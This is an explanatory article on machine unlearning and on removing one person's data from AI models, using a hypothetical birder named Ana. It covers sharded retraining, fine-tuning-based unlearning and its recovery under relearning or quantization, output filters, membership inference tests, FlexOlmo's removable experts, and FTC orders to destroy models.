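These figures assume that staff handle the requests together. If they acted on each request as it arrived, they would retrain one shard per deletion, so 100 deletions would take as much work as training the whole system five times.

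Ana's 800 photographs would almost certainly be spread over all 20 shards, so if she closed her account, the site would have to retrain all 20 models. The site could avoid this by keeping each member's photographs in one shard. But if one specialist had taken most of the pictures of a rare fly, 19 of the 20 models would hardly learn to recognise it.

Sharding also lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. A species with 100 photographs, the minimum for iNaturalist's classifier, would have about five in each shard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the extra work of sharding prohibitive for large language models.

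Engineers at Meta have since found a way to avoid most of the retraining for some smaller models. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built from running totals, so an item can be deleted by subtracting what it added. The engineers assumed that one deletion in 200 would still require a full rebuild. The predictor's accuracy was within two percentage points of sharded training on 11 of 15 datasets, and deletion was on average 4 to 483 times faster on tasks with few categories.

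That is an advance, but those results are for a version that removes only an item's label. In Ana's case, it would remove the label "chiffchaff" but keep what the system had learned from the picture itself. Another version removes the influence of both the label and the picture, but the developer must build the fixed part of the system without any examples that people might later delete. A species classifier would also be unlikely to achieve the largest gains in speed, because it has thousands of categories.

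### Unlearning by further training

Developers who can't afford to retrain a language model usually try to adjust the finished one. Ordinary training reduces a model's error on a text. A simple unlearning method increases the error on the text to forget while keeping it low on other text, by minimising this quantity:

(error on text to keep) − λ × (error on text to forget)

The number λ sets how strongly the method pushes out the unwanted text. Another common method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal signals whenever the model processes the unwanted material.

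It is hard to remove one text from a model without damaging what the model learned from similar ones. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest *Hubble* model. They wanted the model to treat half of the passages they had repeated 256 times as unseen text and to keep the other half intact. All three methods weakened the model's memory of the passages it should have kept. A company that used one of these methods on Ana's comment might also damage what its model had learned from other birders' comments about warblers.

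Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for this kind of damage inside four language models by measuring how much 12 methods changed each model's sensitivity to different texts. When they used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, its sensitivity changed by 7.05% for the hazardous material, 6.04% for harmless material in the same fields and only 0.24% for general text. A test that compared the hazardous material only with general text would have missed most of the unwanted change.

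Image classifiers can also pass the usual tests without matching a retrained model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that the method closest to a retrained model in accuracy differed most from it in the visual features it used for the forgotten pictures. If iNaturalist unlearned Ana's photograph this way, its classifier could have the expected accuracy and still retain traces of the photograph.

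### When forgotten material comes back

Many developers fine-tune models that others have released, so unlearning needs to survive further training. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They used unlearning to suppress a set of dates of twentieth-century events in Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned the model on 80% of the dates and tested it on the other 20%. If the model recovered dates from that 20%, the unlearning had probably hidden them rather than removed them.

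| Model | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning on the other dates | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any unlearning | 68.4% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with two newer techniques | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking, another method, with the same two techniques | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all the lost accuracy with RMU alone, but very little with the newer techniques. The best combination lowered the general knowledge score by only 1.3 percentage points. It also limited recovery on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where accuracy after fine-tuning was 26% and 32% respectively.

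Xiao and colleagues also have a plausible explanation of why older methods fail. Texts on a subject share a few main patterns in the model's internal signals, along with many minor ones. Older methods mostly change the main patterns, which any related text can restore. The researchers estimate how much of a pattern returns after *T* steps of fine-tuning as:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

Here σ² measures how much of the signals' variation the pattern accounts for, and *c* is a constant. Main patterns have a large σ² and return within a few steps, while minor ones take much longer. The researchers developed one of the newer techniques, which directs the unlearning at the minor patterns.

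This is one of the strongest results of 2026, but it concerns removing knowledge of a subject, whereas Ana wants a company to remove one comment without making its model worse at identifying warblers. The researchers also did not test whether the knowledge stays forgotten when the model is compressed or when someone tries to trick it with clever questions.

Other methods have improved too. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.970 out of 1 on a test that combines forgetting invented biographies with remembering everything else. The score fell when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten biographies. This is weak evidence that the model still contained them, because any model can learn a text by training on it. A better test is to compare the model's relearning with that of a model retrained without the biographies. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this kind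 of comparison and found that its method resisted relearning better than older ones but not as well as full retraining.

Compression can restore unlearned material without any new training. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it can run on cheaper hardware. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5, and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes this mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues measured its effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

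Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that four-bit compression restored forgotten content even in models that had passed an audit, while the milder eight-bit compression did not. None of the seven methods achieved strong forgetting and resistance to four-bit compression while keeping the model useful.

Newer methods can help unlearning survive compression. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added weights, so that the changes are large enough to survive the rounding that compresses the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) accounts for compression during unlearning and reports that forgetting is much more durable while the model remains about as useful. A company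 that unlearns Ana's comment should therefore test the compressed version that people will use.

A test of forgetting should also look beyond the chatbot's visible answers. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten private information from the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, without any further training. This matters most when outsiders can access a model's weights or scores.

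These tests usually involve one batch of deletions, but *FIT to Forget* (2026) points out that requests keep arriving on a real platform. A company that adjusted the same model for every request would have to check after each adjustment that it had not damaged the model's other knowledge or restored something it had removed earlier.

### Filtering the output

An output filter checks a chatbot's answer and blocks it if it contains unwanted text. A filter is much cheaper than retraining and can start working the same day. It may be all Ana needs if her only concern is the chatbot repeating her comment word for word.

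A filter that looks only for Ana's exact sentences will miss a version with two words replaced. If it instead blocks every statement that chiffchaffs have darker legs than willow warblers, it will suppress a fact that anyone may repeat. The company also needs a record of her comment to recognise it, so a request to forget the text could lead the company to keep a copy or a digital fingerprint.

The filter is usually separate from the model, so if the company publishes the weights, people who download them can run the model without it. Bogen and colleagues conclude that suppressing outputs can help with some legal aims but cannot guarantee perfect compliance, partly because a filter cannot control what people do with an answer.

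### Whether Ana can prove that a model used her comment

Ana may not know whether a model was trained on her comment. If the developer publishes its training data, as Olmo's did, she can search the data for her comment. Otherwise she could try a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training set. The simplest version checks how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text from their training data better than new text.

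But a model can also predict an easy sentence it has never seen. To account for this, in more powerful tests the tester trains many comparison models, some with the item and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out how well this works.

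The researchers measured success by the probability that the test ranks a random training item above a random unused one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under realistic training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights but 0.553 for one with about a billion, so larger models were not always easier to test. Repeating the data made the test more accurate. For a model with 44 million weights, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and showed it to the model twice.

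The *Hubble* results show the effect of repetition more clearly. For passages from little-known books, the best of four simple tests scored 0.545 when a passage appeared once in the training data, 0.620 when it appeared four times, 0.813 for 16 times and 0.996 for 64. Ana's comment is likely to be near the bottom of that range, where the test is little better than guessing.

A court would also care about false accusations. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which most of the common tests caught only about 2% of the training items when they could wrongly flag no more than 1% of the unused ones. If there were an even chance beforehand that a model had trained on Ana's comment, a positive result from such a test would raise that chance to about two in three. The test would also miss about 98% of the comments that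 the developer had used.

Some older studies reported better results, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many of them compared texts from before a model's training date with texts from after it. Such a test may detect only that the newer texts mention newer events. Getting a chatbot to reproduce a long, distinctive passage is stronger evidence, although failing to do so proves nothing. For most comments, the developer's own records are the only good evidence, and Ana would generally need a regulator or a court to get them.

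The same uncertainty affects unlearning. If a membership test could barely detect Ana's comment before the company removed it, a negative result afterwards does not show that the removal worked.

### Models designed for withdrawal

Developers can make withdrawal easier if they plan for it before training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, describes a language model made from removable parts, called experts. The developers first train a shared model on public data. Each data owner then takes a copy and trains a new expert on its own data while the shared part stays frozen. A component called a router chooses which experts to use for each token. To withdraw a dataset, the operator removes its expert and the matching entry in the router, with no retraining.

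Ai2 compared a version built from public, mathematical, educational and programming data with models trained in the ordinary way on the same sources.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training, same computing but half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary training, all the data and twice the computing | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo therefore scored higher than ordinary training with the same amount of computing, but 3.7 points lower than a model that used all the data and twice the computing. It can also need more computing to run. In a separate test, a version with three active experts used 2.5 times as much per answer as a standard model, but scored 52.8 to the standard model's 49.8.

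When the researchers removed the news expert from a larger version, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Unlike unlearning by further training, removing the expert guarantees that the news collection no longer influences the model, because the remaining experts never trained on it. Experts can still leak data while they are in use. In an extraction test on 10,000 math documents, researchers recovered 0.7% from FlexOlmo, compared with 0.1% from a model that was not trained on the math collection.

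FlexOlmo also has an expert trained on Reddit posts. The design would let Reddit withdraw its whole collection, but Ana could not withdraw one comment without someone retraining that expert. Retraining it would still take much less computation than starting again, since each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens and the shared model on a trillion. The operator would also have to make sure the public data didn't contain another copy of her comment. Anyone who had already downloaded the Reddit expert could keep using it.

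Other designs are meant to forget single items. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory in which each training item has its own entry, so forgetting an item means deleting its entry. The method still counts as approximate, and the developer would need to check what the rest of the model had learned from the item.

A comment is easiest to withdraw from a retrieval system, because deleting the stored comment ends its use at once, as long as the operator also deletes cached copies and any summaries made from it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deletion from changes to a model's weights. Deleting the stored comment has no effect on a model that also trained on it, so a platform that wants its members to be able to withdraw their contributions fully should let AI companies retrieve them but not train on them.

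### Orders to destroy a model

If a company cannot remove unlawfully used data from a model, a regulator may be able to make the company destroy the whole model. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, first required this in 2019 in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly collected Facebook users' data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

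The case of Everalbum, a photo storage company, is closer to Ana's situation. Everalbum had promised to delete the photographs of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them, and it used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition. In January 2021 the FTC told it to delete the photographs of people who had left and, within 90 days, to destroy the models it had built with users' pictures. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a model is a product of the data, so deleting only the data would let the company keep the benefit.

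In March 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected data from children without their parents' permission. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes a report suggesting that the remedy could become routine. The FTC used it again in 2023 against Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition on its customers.

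The agency has since become more reluctant to order such deletions. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying on 30 March 2026 that people saw them as "the more extreme measures". Law360 reported that he also said all options remained on the table.

On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photographs to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, which its privacy policy did not allow. The settlement imposed no fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. But according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them.

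Destroying a model avoids the technical problems of unlearning. The regulator doesn't have to measure what one photograph contributed, because the order covers every model built with the data. But complying also destroys what the company built from everyone else's data. The FTC cases involved broken promises, improper collection or other unfair practices, so they would be little help to Ana against a company that lawfully trained on her public comment. In Europe, regulators could order a company to erase a model if the training broke data protection law.

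An order also works only on copies the company controls. Clarifai had the photographs for about 12 years before it certified their deletion, and did not say how long the models had been in use. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them are still running.
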